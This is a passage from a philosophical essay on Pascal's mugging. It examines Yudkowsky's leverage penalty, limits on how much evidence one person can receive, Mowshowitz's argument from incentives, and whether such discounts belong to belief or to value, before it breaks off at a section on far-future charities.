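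A prior also can't help when the probabilities are given in the question. Would you rather have a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people for certain, or a 10 percent chance of 10¹⁰² happy people and a 90 percent chance that humanity dies out now? The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but most people would presumably choose the certainty. No one in the example makes an incredible claim or holds a suspiciously special position, and 10 percent is not a tiny chance. If you prefer the certainty, you don't value lives in proportion to their number when the numbers are this large, and that might also be why you refuse the mugger.

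A defender can answer that the penalty was meant to settle what to believe about the mugger, and that people's preferences between imaginary universes are a different subject. That seems right but incomplete. One participant in the same exchange was not enthusiastic about imposing a leverage penalty by hand, but suspected that a better prior would produce something like it. A reasoner using such a prior would start from the fact that he is a small part of the world he reasons about. He would ask how the universe came to be so large and how he came to be the person on whom it all depended. The mugger has given some explanation of the universe's size by describing the computers in his world, but he hasn't explained why, with so many people to choose from, he came to you.

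## Updating when the evidence is overwhelming

So far the mugger has offered only his word, but in *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky has him offer evidence. The victim has refused to pay because he puts his chance of affecting a googolplex people at about one in a googolplex. The mugger's shabby clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in them, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. People on the next street start screaming. An image of the mugger appears in the gap, seated at a console with a green button that will save a googolplex lives, and he asks for the five dollars again.

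The victim still refuses to pay. He now accepts that the mugger has powers from outside our world, but not that paying him will save a googolplex people. The mugger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for observatories to confirm it. That wouldn't help either, because raising odds of one in a googolplex to even odds takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than any human being can take in. The mugger vanishes, and the screams go on. Yudkowsky calls such a victim a Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books.

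A few days later, the victim is at work in a physics institute when a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. He rejects them because, if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people, and we could prevent all those lives by destroying ourselves first. She asks whether her own actions might be so finely balanced that they make no difference to that future. He answers that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so her share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion, which would still mean she affects far more people than he can believe.

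The second case is more troubling than the first because nobody is asking for money and the evidence is as good as science can provide. But a leverage penalty doesn't quite require the physicist to reject the equations. It lowers the prior of a world in which a googolplex people exist and a few of us decide their fate, and the equations could also be true in a world where humanity never uses them to create those people. He could therefore accept the equations and conclude that something will almost certainly stop us from using them that way. This lets him keep the physics, but it also has him infer humanity's future with near certainty from a discovery about dark energy, which is an extreme form of the doomsday argument.

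### How much evidence one person can receive

Yudkowsky's ceiling on evidence assumes a century of sensory data at a megabit per second, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. But one bit of sensory data can provide more than one bit of evidence. As one commenter on the post pointed out, the rules of probability allow a single sensory bit to have a likelihood ratio of 3↑↑↑3 if you were certain enough beforehand that it would come out the other way.

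Nobody can be that certain, because senses make mistakes. Suppose each bit has a one in a trillion chance of being wrong. Even a bit that you could receive only by error if the hypothesis were false would then turn up one time in a trillion, so its likelihood ratio is at most about 10¹², or 40 bits of evidence. If every bit for a century is as favourable as this and the errors are independent, the total is

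(10¹²)^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 10^(4 × 10¹⁶).

Yudkowsky gives a much looser ceiling of 10^(10²⁶), which he calls absurdly generous. Both ceilings are far below a googolplex, 10^(10¹⁰⁰). At the tighter rate, nine perfectly chosen sensory bits could overcome a prior of one in a googol, but overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take about 2.6 × 10⁸³ centuries. In up-arrow notation, 3↑↑4 is below both ceilings, 3↑↑5 is far above both, and the mugger's 3↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

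The real limit is far lower, because the errors are not independent. A dream, a drug or a clever trick can make everything you see misleading at once. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) study such failures in archaeology, court cases and tests of whether a number is prime. They find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. In the prime tests, ignoring systemic failure can make the false-negative rate look up to 2⁸⁰ times smaller than it is.

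Suppose, for example, that each witness to an event is right 99 times in 100, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something makes all of them confirm the event whether or not it happened.

| Witnesses who all confirm it | Likelihood ratio if they are independent | Likelihood ratio allowing for a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 98 |
| 3 | about 970,000 | about 9,600 |
| 10 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | about 9,000 |
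| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁹ | about 3,700 |

Unanimous witnesses can never raise the odds past about 10,000 to 1. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees slightly weakens the case, because at least one of a hundred honest witnesses would probably have disagreed. Hearing screams from the next street doesn't add much evidence either, since you may be dreaming.

Evidence that reaches you through other people has a similar limit. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, suggests that the risk of error or lying limits the strength of reported evidence to about a million to one in practice, and often to much less. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes considers a famous report of telepathy. He writes that he was not there and can only affirm that someone reported the experiment. If deception was more likely than telepathy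 to begin with, more astonishing results mostly strengthen the case for deception.

The size of the mugger's world makes this worse. Another commenter imagines a lottery on a planet of a trillion people, where one person wins and pranksters dressed as lottery officials steal the identity cards of one person in a million. A million people then meet a false official, and one meets a real one. On a planet with a thousand times as many people and still only one winner, a billion meet a false official. The same applies to anyone who seems to hold the fate of a googolplex people in his hands, because among that many people even a tiny rate of hallucination gives vast numbers the same experience.

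Yudkowsky warns against using the doubt that you might be deluded too freely. Someone who accepts a prior of one in a million without question, and then answers all contrary evidence by saying he might be deluded, is a Muggle in practice. To avoid that, you have to estimate how often such delusions occur. The possibility that you are dreaming also matters less to your decision than to your belief because, as another reader of the post observed, you don't lose five real dollars by paying in a dream. If you think there is a 99.9 percent chance that you are asleep, the expected cost of paying falls to half a cent. The rival explanations that matter most to your decision are therefore those in which you are awake and the mugger is performing a trick, or has real powers and is lying.

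### Paying someone you don't believe

The leverage penalty does not have to produce the Muggle's behaviour. Suppose your prior for saving 3↑↑↑3 lives is 1/3↑↑↑3, and the open sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion to one. Your posterior is about 10⁹/3↑↑↑3, so the expected number of lives saved is

10⁹/3↑↑↑3 × 3↑↑↑3 = 10⁹.

In Yudkowsky's second version of the dialogue, the victim tells the mugger that he is almost certainly lying but gives him the five dollars. The victim would have valued an offer of 3↑↑↑4 lives equally, because the number of lives cancels out and only the strength of the evidence matters. The Muggle had treated a tiny credence as zero, even though the payoff was correspondingly large.

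Hanson commented that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to propose scenarios in which it failed. But Yudkowsky found the reasoning suspiciously clever, and he was nervous about somebody handing over money while claiming to be so sure that it would do no good.

The result holds for any number and any evidence. Call your leverage *L*, which cannot be negative, and suppose its expected value before any evidence is at most *k*, as the counting argument implies for someone who reasons by self-sampling. You can split that expected value into the part from cases where you have experience *E* and the part from cases where you don't:

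*k* ≥ P(*E*) × (expected *L* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × (expected *L* given not *E*).

The second part is never negative, so you can drop it and divide by P(*E*):

expected leverage given *E* ≤ *k*/P(*E*).

If *k* is 100, as Yudkowsky supposes, and the experience *E* had a one in a billion chance of happening, your expected leverage cannot exceed 100 billion lives, whatever the mugger promises. The same reasoning limits how strongly you can believe in any particular amount. Your credence that at least *X* lives depend on you is at most *k*/*X* before the evidence and at most *k*/(*X* × P(*E*)) after it.

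| Lives that depend on you | Highest credence beforehand | Highest credence after seeing the sky open |
|---|---|---|
| A million | 1 in 10,000 | no limit |
| A trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in a billion |
| A googol | 10⁻⁹⁸ | 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 100/3↑↑↑3 | 10¹¹/3↑↑↑3 |

Seeing the sky open can therefore convince you that a million lives are at stake, but not a googol. This makes paying the mugger look less strange. One reader argued that even if the mugger's claim about 3↑↑↑3 lives is false, he may still be able to save a billion, which would be reason enough to give him five dollars.

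The bound also sets a minimum for the evidence you would need to believe him. To be half convinced that *N* lives depend on you, you must have had an experience whose prior probability was no more than 2*k*/*N*. Yudkowsky says coherence requires your experiences to be at least as improbable as your leverage is large. No human experience is improbable enough to meet this requirement when *N* is 3↑↑↑3.

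*P*(*E*) should cover only the features of the experience that are evidence about your leverage. The exact pattern of the flames was also extremely improbable, but it was equally improbable whether or not the mugger was honest. Including it would raise the limit without giving you any reason to expect more leverage. You can also apply the rule to a single day, with *k* as your expected leverage that morning. Earlier evidence, such as signs that you live near the beginning of human history, may already have raised *k* far above 100.

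Readers of *Pascal's Muggle* tested the penalty with two further cases. One reader asked whether passers-by who overhear the offer, and who control nobody's fate, can believe the mugger even though his victim can't. Their prior is almost as low as the victim's, because if ten people overhear a genuine offer in a world of *N* people, a random inhabitant has a ten in *N* chance of being one of them.

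The other case seems to break the ceiling on evidence. Imagine a world where *N* simulated beings all see a label identifying them as simulated, while a hundred billion people, including you, see no label. If that world is real, you can tell at a glance that you are not among the *N*, however large *N* is. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not considered this. But the glance shows which group you would belong to if that world existed, not that it exists. With self-sampling, seeing no label is evidence against that world, because nearly everyone there sees one. This multiplies the odds of that world by about 10¹¹/*N*, which restores the penalty. With self-indication, that factor disappears, and so does the upper limit on expected leverage from which the bound is derived.

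### Whether the victim pays once simplicity counts too

The bound limits what an offer can be worth, but it isn't enough to justify refusing. Without any surprising evidence, P(*E*) is close to 1 and the limit is about 100 lives, far more than the thousandth of a life that five dollars would otherwise save. You also need the complexity penalty, which Yudkowsky recommends, to bring the offer's value below a thousandth of a life. But he calculates the victim's change of mind using only the leverage penalty, and adding the complexity penalty can reverse that result.

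With self-sampling and an ordinary world of 100 billion people, the mugger's promise was worth at most 100 billion lives before the discount for complexity. The table shows how that value depends on the number of extra bits his story needs.

| Extra bits in the mugger's story | Value before the sky opens | Value after evidence of a billion to one | Evidence needed before you pay |
|---|---|---|---|
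| 60 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ lives | about 90 lives | 14 bits |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ lives | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ lives | 54 bits |
| 332 | about 10⁻⁸⁹ lives | about 10⁻⁸⁰ lives | 286 bits |

If the story takes 60 bits, you refuse at first and pay when the sky opens, which is probably what most people would do. If it takes 332 bits, as Yudkowsky's remarks about a promise of a googol lives suggest, you keep your money even after the sky opens. You are still better off than the original Muggle, because the 286 bits of evidence you need don't grow with the promise. But 286 bits means odds of about 10⁸⁶ to 1, and if tricks and lies limit the evidence to something like a billion to one, you will never get that much.

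### Revising the prior

Yudkowsky says he would react differently from either victim. On seeing the gap in the sky, he would hand the mugger the five dollars and ask whether he could pay another twenty for some other requests. He would also rethink the reasoning that gave him a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3, rather than multiply that number by a billion.

Under his rule, if you gave a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then see evidence of 10¹⁰ to 1 in its favour, you should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the prior was wrong, rather than settle on 10⁻⁹⁰. The rule applies only to claims singled out in advance. A reader objected that the dice in a long board game routinely produce sequences that improbable, but nobody writes those sequences down before the game.

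A good argument supports this rule. If a hypothesis is false, the chance of meeting evidence that favours it by at least *R* to 1 is at most 1/*R*. Someone who tested one false hypothesis a day would meet evidence favouring it by 10¹⁰ to 1, on average, at most once in ten billion days, or about 27 million years. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that you set the prior wrongly, and that the evidence would be unsurprising if you had. The mistake is then at least 10,000 times as likely an explanation as the coincidence.

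In the dialogue, the two men had only been imagining that the sky opened. The mugger points out that his victim took him seriously in the imagined scene. The evidence there cannot have been stronger than 10^(10²⁶) to 1, so the victim must already give the promise a probability of at least 1 in 10^(10²⁶). At that probability, the expected value of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives is worth far more than five dollars.

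The mugger is using a respectable method, which runs probability theory backwards to measure how strongly we believe things. *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), a chapter by Jaynes, credits the method to the statistician I. J. Good. The forum post *I need help* sets out the steps. You imagine evidence that would leave you in real doubt about a claim, then divide the odds you would give the claim after seeing that evidence by the evidence's likelihood ratio. The result is your prior odds. If you would be undecided about telepathy after someone correctly guessed twenty coin tosses in a row, your prior odds for telepathy are about one in a million.

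A lower ceiling on evidence makes the mugger's argument stronger. If evidence of only a billion to one would bring you to even odds, your present odds are already one in a billion. You can reach nearly the same conclusion without likelihood ratios, because once he has named his number,

credence now ≥ (chance that the sky opens) × (credence you would then have).

If you think there is a one in a billion chance that the sky will open as evidence for the promise, and seeing this would raise your credence in the promise to one half, then your credence now should be at least one in two billion. The same minimum applies to larger promised payoffs, unless a larger payoff makes the sky less likely to open or makes you less ready to believe the promise if it does.

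Yudkowsky still refuses to pay. He concedes that his position is incoherent and defends it as a consequence of limited computing power. Suppose a theorem *X* follows from axioms he accepts, but he hasn't noticed, so he gives it a probability of 50 percent. Someone then shows him a lemma *Y* that clearly seems to follow from the axioms and to imply *X*. He now gives *X* and *Y* together 90 percent, and *X* alone 91. In the same way, he argues, seeing the sky open could show him that his prior was a mistake, but the mugger has to produce the evidence and can't just ask him to imagine it.

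I think this explains how a reasonable person could come to hold inconsistent credences, but it doesn't justify keeping them. The mugger's argument is like the lemma *Y* because it shows the victim something that follows from what he already admits. Yudkowsky stops giving *X* 50 percent once he sees *Y*. Likewise, the victim should respond to the mugger's argument by either raising his credence in the promise or no longer saying that the open sky would persuade him.

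He could reply that the sky would prompt him to discover arguments he can't foresee now, but he can already foresee that there might be some. Suppose he thinks there is a one in a million chance that the leverage penalty is mistaken, and that without it the mugger's claim would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, however many lives are at stake. His credence in the claim is then at least 10⁻¹⁰⁶, and a promise of a googolplex lives easily makes up for so small a probability. To avoid this result, he must be practically certain that the penalty is right, and then no shock should make him doubt it.

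Yudkowsky also argues that he cannot raise his credence in every strange claim just because he sometimes makes mistakes, since his credences would then sum to more than 1. But the limit of 1 applies only to credences held at the same time. He would form these credences in different conversations, so he could give every promise a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁶ after hearing it.

One commenter asked why an AI that expects such a scene to be a hallucination would not bind itself in advance to treat it as one. That seems to be the right question about anyone who plans to revise their view. If you now think the revision would be a mistake, you should want to prevent it, and if you think it would be right, you should already give the promise more credence. The victim who pays without believing avoids this dilemma because he can predict exactly how he will react to the sky, and the prediction fits his current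 prior. But he must accept that nothing could ever convince him of the number itself.

### Refusing first and paying afterwards

In *Pascal's Muggle Pays*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2017) refuses to pay the mugger at first and pays when the sky opens, but he rejects the leverage penalty as a "crude hack". Even before the sky opens, he thinks the mugger's claim has far more than five chances in a googolplex of being true, so he admits that his initial refusal looks like a contradiction.

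Mowshowitz explains that a decision to pay also affects who asks. Robbers carry guns instead of bananas because people hand over their wallets to someone with a gun. If people paid strangers for naming enormous numbers, more strangers would name them. Once the sky has opened, he no longer has to worry that paying will encourage cheats, because the display must have cost more than five dollars and anyone capable of it has easier ways to get money. He still thinks he is probably dreaming, hypnotised or mad.

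He doesn't want to ignore large numbers altogether. If you can check that a project will save 20,000 birds, you should care much more about it than about one that will save 2,000. But you should not reward a person for picking a larger number without evidence.

A commenter replied that without a leverage penalty, the cost of attracting liars is trivial compared with even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex people. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a policy of paying attracts a million liars and you give each of them five dollars. If five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life, you have lost a thousand lives. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that one offer to save a googolplex lives is honest, or almost any other credence you could write down, the expected number of lives saved is still far greater than a thousand.

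Mowshowitz answers that people in other worlds reason as he does. They include the mugger's own people, who might never have built their simulations if they had spent their time cheating one another in this way. On this view, his refusal is linked to benefits as vast as those the mugger offers. This may be so, but the argument requires an estimate of how his choice in an alley relates to the history of an unknown civilisation, and he gives no reason to expect the benefits linked to refusing to be larger than those the mugger offers.

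He also appeals to limited computing power. Hearing the claim raises his credence from roughly 1/3↑↑↑↑3 to a number he could write with ordinary exponents, and seeing the sky open raises it to one he could write without them. But he keeps to the decision rule he chose before the mugger spoke, when he gave little weight to the possibility that such an offer would be honest. That rule protects his money, but if his credence after hearing the claim really is that much higher, the expected payoff is enormous and he is declining to act on it.

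The argument about incentives is much stronger when something else has already limited the promise's value. Suppose that, after both penalties, an unsupported promise is worth a hundredth of a life, which is ten times its price. You would pay if you considered the offer on its own. But if a reputation for paying attracts more than nine additional liars for each such offer, the policy of paying costs more than it gains, and you should refuse until someone shows you evidence that a liar could not afford to fake.

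## Checking whether the discount is still a belief

Mowshowitz's argument about incentives gives you a reason not to pay without changing your credence in the offer, whereas a leverage penalty lowers that credence. Yudkowsky points out in *Pascal's Muggle* that a penalty on probability affects what we believe as well as what we do, so it ought to match something in the world. If you adopted the penalty mainly to keep five dollars, you may only have expressed your reluctance to pay in mathematical form, without forming a new belief.

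### Keeping belief and value apart

The statistician Leonard Savage published the usual model of rational choice in 1954. *Expected utility and mathematical expectation* (1990) lists its ingredients as acts, consequences and states of nature, where the state determines which consequence each act leads to. For the mugger's victim, paying is an act, the mugger's honesty is part of the state, and the rescue of 3↑↑↑3 people is a consequence. You have credences in states, which should depend on evidence, and utilities for consequences, which should depend on what you care about. You shouldn't adjust either to suit the other. For example, a farmer who needs rain has no more reason to expect it than a neighbour who wants a dry day for a wedding.

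In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure someone's credences from their choices. Choices depend on both beliefs and values, so he began with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to you in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If you prefer one prize to another but don't mind which you get on heads and which on tails, your credence in heads is one half. But it matters enormously in itself whether 3↑↑↑3 people are in danger, as the mugger claims, so your credence in that claim is hard to infer from your choices.

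One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* thinks the search for a penalty breaks the rule of separation. In the commenter's view, people decide that their values are "not up for grabs", discover that their expected payoffs don't converge, and change their probabilities instead. The commenter argues that probabilities are even less up for grabs, because utilities at least exist to express preferences, while probabilities should match the world. The commenter is right to object to the motive, since wanting the sums to converge is not evidence. But someone can look for a penalty for a bad reason and still find a correct one, so it is more useful to check what the new credences depend on.

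### A test with insects

We can check this by keeping the facts fixed and changing only the values. Suppose a woman sits on a council that will decide whether to spray a marsh. An entomologist tells her that her vote will settle the fate of a trillion insects. She doesn't care about insects and, given the evidence, puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against his being right. Overnight, without learning anything new, she comes to care about each insect a thousandth as much as about a person. If he is right, her vote now matters as much to her as a billion human lives.

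Suppose her prior divides each hypothesis's probability by the utility at stake, counting any stake below one life as one life. Her odds that the entomologist is right then fall a billionfold by morning, to 1 in a million, and she has to conclude that he is almost certainly wrong. A colleague who has the same evidence but doesn't care about insects still believes him. If her prior instead depends on the number of insects whose fates she controls, her odds don't change, because that number is a trillion on both days.

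A penalty that fails this test reassures people about exactly the harms they worry about most. If someone began to care about the victims of something she was doing, her concern would itself give her a reason to think she had few victims.

The change in her values can't come with new evidence. If she came to care about insects because she learned that they feel pain, she has learned a fact about them. The change also has to be private, because once a swindler knows that she loves insects, he will make promises about them, and she should trust strangers' promises about insects less. That fall in credence is legitimate because it depends on what liars are likely to say.

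| Discount | What it depends on | Does her credence change when only her values do? |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's motives | What honest and dishonest speakers tend to promise | No, if the speaker doesn't know her values |
| Past experience | How much good earlier actions did | No, if she re-scores the earlier actions too |
| Simplicity | Length of the shortest program | No |
| Computing cost | Number of steps | No |
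| Leverage | How many others' fates depend on one agent | No, if the count ignores whom she cares about |
| Dividing by the payoff | Utility | Yes |

Karnofsky's prior needs its condition because it describes how much *good* actions do. Suppose the woman mowed a field last week and killed a million insects. Her old values gave the mowing no weight, but under her new ones it was a harm equal to a thousand deaths. If she keeps a normal prior with a standard deviation of one life, the mowing lies a thousand standard deviations from the average, and she would have to doubt that it killed many insects. She can avoid this by using her new values to recalculate the prior's spread from her whole history.

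A leverage penalty can also fail the test indirectly. If she counts only the beings that matter to her, she will start counting the insects when she starts to care about them. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because it counts nodes in a causal network, whether or not anyone values them.

Credences that pass this test can't guarantee a finite expected payoff for every set of values. As long as infinitely many outcomes have some credence, some values make the sum diverge, and credences that pass the test stay the same when you adopt those values. Guaranteeing convergence for everyone requires a penalty that depends on each person's utilities.

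One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* imagines an offer that falls into this gap. The mugger runs a long series of simulated civilisations and approaches a few people in each. For five dollars, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one inhabitant in a billion gets this offer, so such power isn't especially rare. Yudkowsky's count limits how many agents can decide one person's fate, but a speck of dust doesn't decide anyone's. A penalty on utility would apply to the offer, because a googolplex tiny harms add up to an enormous one, but a penalty on control over people's fates would not.

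### The person standing next to the victim

A belief about the world also shouldn't depend on whether you have a decision to make. Passers-by who overhear the offer but control nobody's fate are therefore a problem for the leverage penalty. The reader who raised the objection imagined a few of them starting to interfere, until others reminded them that interfering would cut the chance of success by a factor of 3↑↑↑3.

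Such bystanders are almost as rare as victims, and under self-sampling they should cut the odds that the mugger is honest by as much as the victim should. Suppose the world contains 10²⁰ people if he is honest and 10¹¹ if he is lying, and that ten people overhear him in either case. A random inhabitant's chance of being one of the ten is 10 in 10²⁰ if he is honest and 10 in 10¹¹ if he is lying. The tens cancel, so the odds fall by a factor of a billion for each bystander, as they do for the victim.

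So the discount applies to anyone in a small group near the decision, whether or not they have leverage. Another commenter noted that this includes the mugger, who is also just one person among 3↑↑↑3. If the discount did depend on leverage, the victim could remove it by dropping his last five dollars down a drain. Once he couldn't pay, nobody's fate would depend on him, and he would be free to believe the mugger. On the corrected version, his credence stays the same because he is still one of the few people who were in the alley.

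The answer is harder to accept when a larger world also has more bystanders. Suppose the mugger broadcasts his offer to everyone in whichever world is real, without revealing who is where. Hearing the broadcast is no more surprising in the large world than in the small one, so a listener applies no discount. The victim still cuts the odds a billionfold, even though both know the same facts about the mugger.

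They stop disagreeing if they talk. If the victim telephones a listener picked at random, that listener's chance of getting the call was 1 in 10²⁰ in the large world and 1 in 10¹¹ in the small one, so he should now cut his odds on the large world a billionfold as well. The objection therefore doesn't show that the penalty lets two people in the same alley disagree. But this answer requires you to treat a stranger's telephone call as powerful evidence that the universe is small. People who reject the doomsday argument will probably reject this too, for the same reason.

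### Choosing a prior for what it makes you do

Some people accept that their prior serves a practical purpose and see nothing wrong with that. Their argument starts from the three-way choice between recklessness, timidity and intransitivity. Beckstead and Thomas introduce this choice with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of giving ten years, then one with a 0.999² probability of giving a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

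Refusing one of the swaps can also commit you to refusing changes that seem clearly better. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change raises the prize to 10,000 lives, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. That seems clearly better. The next change raises the prize to 100,000 lives, with 998 saved in the bad case. After a thousand such steps, you have a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and save nobody in the bad case. A timid theory implies that, in some case of this kind, the final raffle is no better than the original. If betterness is transitive, the theory also implies that at least one step is not an improvement, even though each step multiplies the likely rescue by ten and saves at most one fewer life in the bad case.

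Putting a limit on value may not help much either. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that value is bounded, and you handle your uncertainty by maximising expected utility across theories of value. Beckstead and Thomas argue that any credence in a reckless theory then makes you reckless.

Philosophers sometimes call the remaining way out *dogmatism*. A dogmatist lets value grow without limit and keeps transitivity, so he accepts recklessness in theory. But he adopts a prior under which the probability of having a large effect falls at least in proportion to its size. Recklessness then does little harm, because he rarely expects to meet an offer that would exploit it. He can still have reason to vote, since in a close election among *N* people, his chance of deciding the result may be about 1 in *N* and the total benefit about *N* times the benefit to one person, and he has evidence about how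 elections work. He resists only arguments that start from his inability to rule something out.

The obvious objection is that this is motivated reasoning. One defender of dogmatism replies that everyone's beliefs rest on something similar. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If your prior assigns equal probability to all sequences of any given length, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half, however long the run. To learn anything, you have to start by favouring regular sequences over irregular ones. Experience can't justify that starting point, because you need it to learn from experience. So if we may prefer simple hypotheses because we couldn't get by otherwise, perhaps we may also adopt a prior because it keeps our decisions sane.

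A critic answered that usefulness doesn't single out simplicity. You could give one strange, complicated hypothesis a large head start, favour simple hypotheses in every other case, and still learn about everything else. The defender had no good reply and admitted that the defence of simplicity had holes. This objection weakens the case for simplicity as much as it weakens the comparison.

A better reason to treat the two differently is that a preference for simple hypotheses helps you predict the next toss whatever result you want and whether or not you care about insects, while the dogmatic prior is useful only to people whose values have no limit. In its strict form, the dogmatic prior also has to change when their values do. A dogmatist could fix this by counting the insects affected instead of their utility. He would then pass the test but lose the guarantee of convergence that was his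 reason for choosing the prior.

Dogmatism doesn't help with the devil's tickets either, because their probabilities are part of the offer. Its defender concedes this and presents dogmatism as a way to avoid reckless choices in practice, not as a solution to the paradox.

Another critic objected to giving infinite payoffs a probability of exactly zero, since a powerful demon might be deceiving us about everything. The defender answered that probabilities mean little apart from decisions, so saying that a scenario has probability zero only describes how one will decide about it. That answers the objection but creates a bigger problem. If a credence is only a policy for acting, then "I am certain that he is lying" means "I have decided not to pay", and the dogmatist has no reason to doubt the mugger apart from that decision.

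Keeping the credence and changing the rule for acting on it would be more straightforward. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post replying to Beckstead and Thomas, treats formal decision theory as a tool we can set aside when huge values make it fail. This respects the separation, because it does not make the mugger's promise any less probable. Anyone who follows this advice still has to decide which values count as huge, and an ordinary argument about public health or war might involve a trillion lives.

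### When high stakes raise the bar

Some epistemologists think practical stakes help determine whether you know something or are justified in believing it outright, a view called pragmatic encroachment. To see why, suppose you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays. If you only want to deposit a small cheque, you can take this as settled and wait until Saturday. If you would lose your house by missing a payment, you should check, although your evidence is the same.

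In its usual form, the view doesn't say that higher stakes change your credence. You may be 98 percent confident about the bank in both cases, but the stakes affect how confident you have to be before you can stop considering the alternative. The mugger's argument doesn't require you to believe him outright.

Pragmatic encroachment may even favour the mugger. To ignore him, Pascal would want to treat "he is lying" as settled, but that is also an outright belief with high stakes. If Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and the promise is 10¹⁸ days, he can reasonably treat it as settled only if his credence that the man is lying is at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁸. This is the price test again, and a larger promise requires a still higher credence. On a stronger version of the view, stakes change credences directly. That would lower Pascal's credence in the promise, but it would also lead the woman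 on the council to disbelieve the entomologist because she had begun to care.

### Moving the discount from probability to value

Choices alone may not show whether a discount belongs to belief or to value. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane drew attention to this difficulty in 1990. If the value of a consequence can vary with the state of the world, choices determine only the product of probability and utility in each state. Doubling the probability of a state relative to the others and halving the utility of everything that happens in it would leave every choice the same.

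Suppose, for example, that a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and you are indifferent between receiving a dollar only in the first case and receiving a dollar only in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to you in both cases, you think they are equally likely. But you are then also indifferent between receiving 100 yen only in the first case and 200 yen only in the second. If a yen is worth the same to you in both cases, you think the first is twice as likely as the second. Your choices don't show which currency has the constant value.

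The earlier example of two worlds, one with 10 people and one with 1,000, shows what this does to a leverage penalty. In each world, one person holds a button. You hold the button, and before you allowed for your position, you considered the worlds equally likely. You must choose between saving all ten people if the world is small and saving 500 people if it is large. Self-sampling makes the small world 100 times as probable as the large one. Alternatively, you can leave the probabilities equal and count each person in the large world a hundredth as much as each person in the small one.

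| | Penalty as belief | Penalty as value |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the small world | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| Credence in the large world | 1/101 | 1/2 |
| Weight of a life in the small world | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of a life in the large world | 1 | 1/100 |
| Value of saving 10 if the world is small | 9.9 | 5 |
| Value of saving 500 if the world is large | 4.95 | 2.5 |

Either way, saving the ten is worth exactly twice as much as saving the 500, and the same option comes out ahead in both columns whatever numbers you put in. The same is true of the mugging. If the mugger promises to save a googol lives and the ordinary world contains 100 billion people, you can multiply the odds that he is honest by 10⁻⁸⁹, or leave the odds alone and multiply the weight of every life in his world by 10⁻⁸⁹. Wei Dai's proposal to value people less when they are harder to locate adjusts the weights in this way, though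 one commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* observes that Yudkowsky obviously doesn't interpret the penalty like that.

This move solves several problems. The victim who pays when the sky opens no longer has to insist that the mugger is lying. He can say that the mugger is probably honest and that his own five dollars will probably save 3↑↑↑3 people, each of whom counts for almost nothing. The physicist can accept the equations for dark energy and also expect his descendants to use them. Nobody has to infer from their own birth rank that humanity will die out soon.

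He gives up equal concern for everyone. A person in the large world counts for less only because many other people exist, even if they make no difference to her life. Beckstead and Thomas object to timid theories on similar grounds, since these theories make the value of creating lives here depend on what happens in galaxies we can't influence. For the woman on the council, her neighbours would matter less in the scenarios where the universe was full of life. Anyone who makes this move also can no longer use the penalty as a reason to believe larger promises less.

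If credences only summarise choices, both columns describe the same person, and there is no fact about which of the two you are doing. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* holds instead that two descriptions can yield the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. That seems right about the people in this example. The person in the belief column expects to be in a small world and would be astonished to meet an eleventh inhabitant, while the person in the value column would not be surprised at all.

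Surprise is hard to measure, but in 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed adding evidence about what people would choose under stated hypothetical probabilities. Suppose you are told that the two worlds are equally likely given everything you know, including who you are. If you would now save the 500, your penalty was a belief, which you dropped because you got better information. If you would still save the ten, you were counting people in large worlds for less all along. Most people would presumably save the 500. If they also want a leverage penalty, they have to defend it as a claim about which world they are in.

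## Applying the discounts to claims about the far future

Charities that work to prevent human extinction make an offer that resembles the mugger's. They ask for a little money and point to the enormous number of people who may live if humanity doesn't die out soon. Because that number is so large, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction seems to be worth more than anything else the money could buy. Unlike the mugger, the charities claim no magical powers, and their numbers come largely from astronomy. But a donor still has to decide how likely it is that so many lives depend on what people do now.

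### How many people there could be

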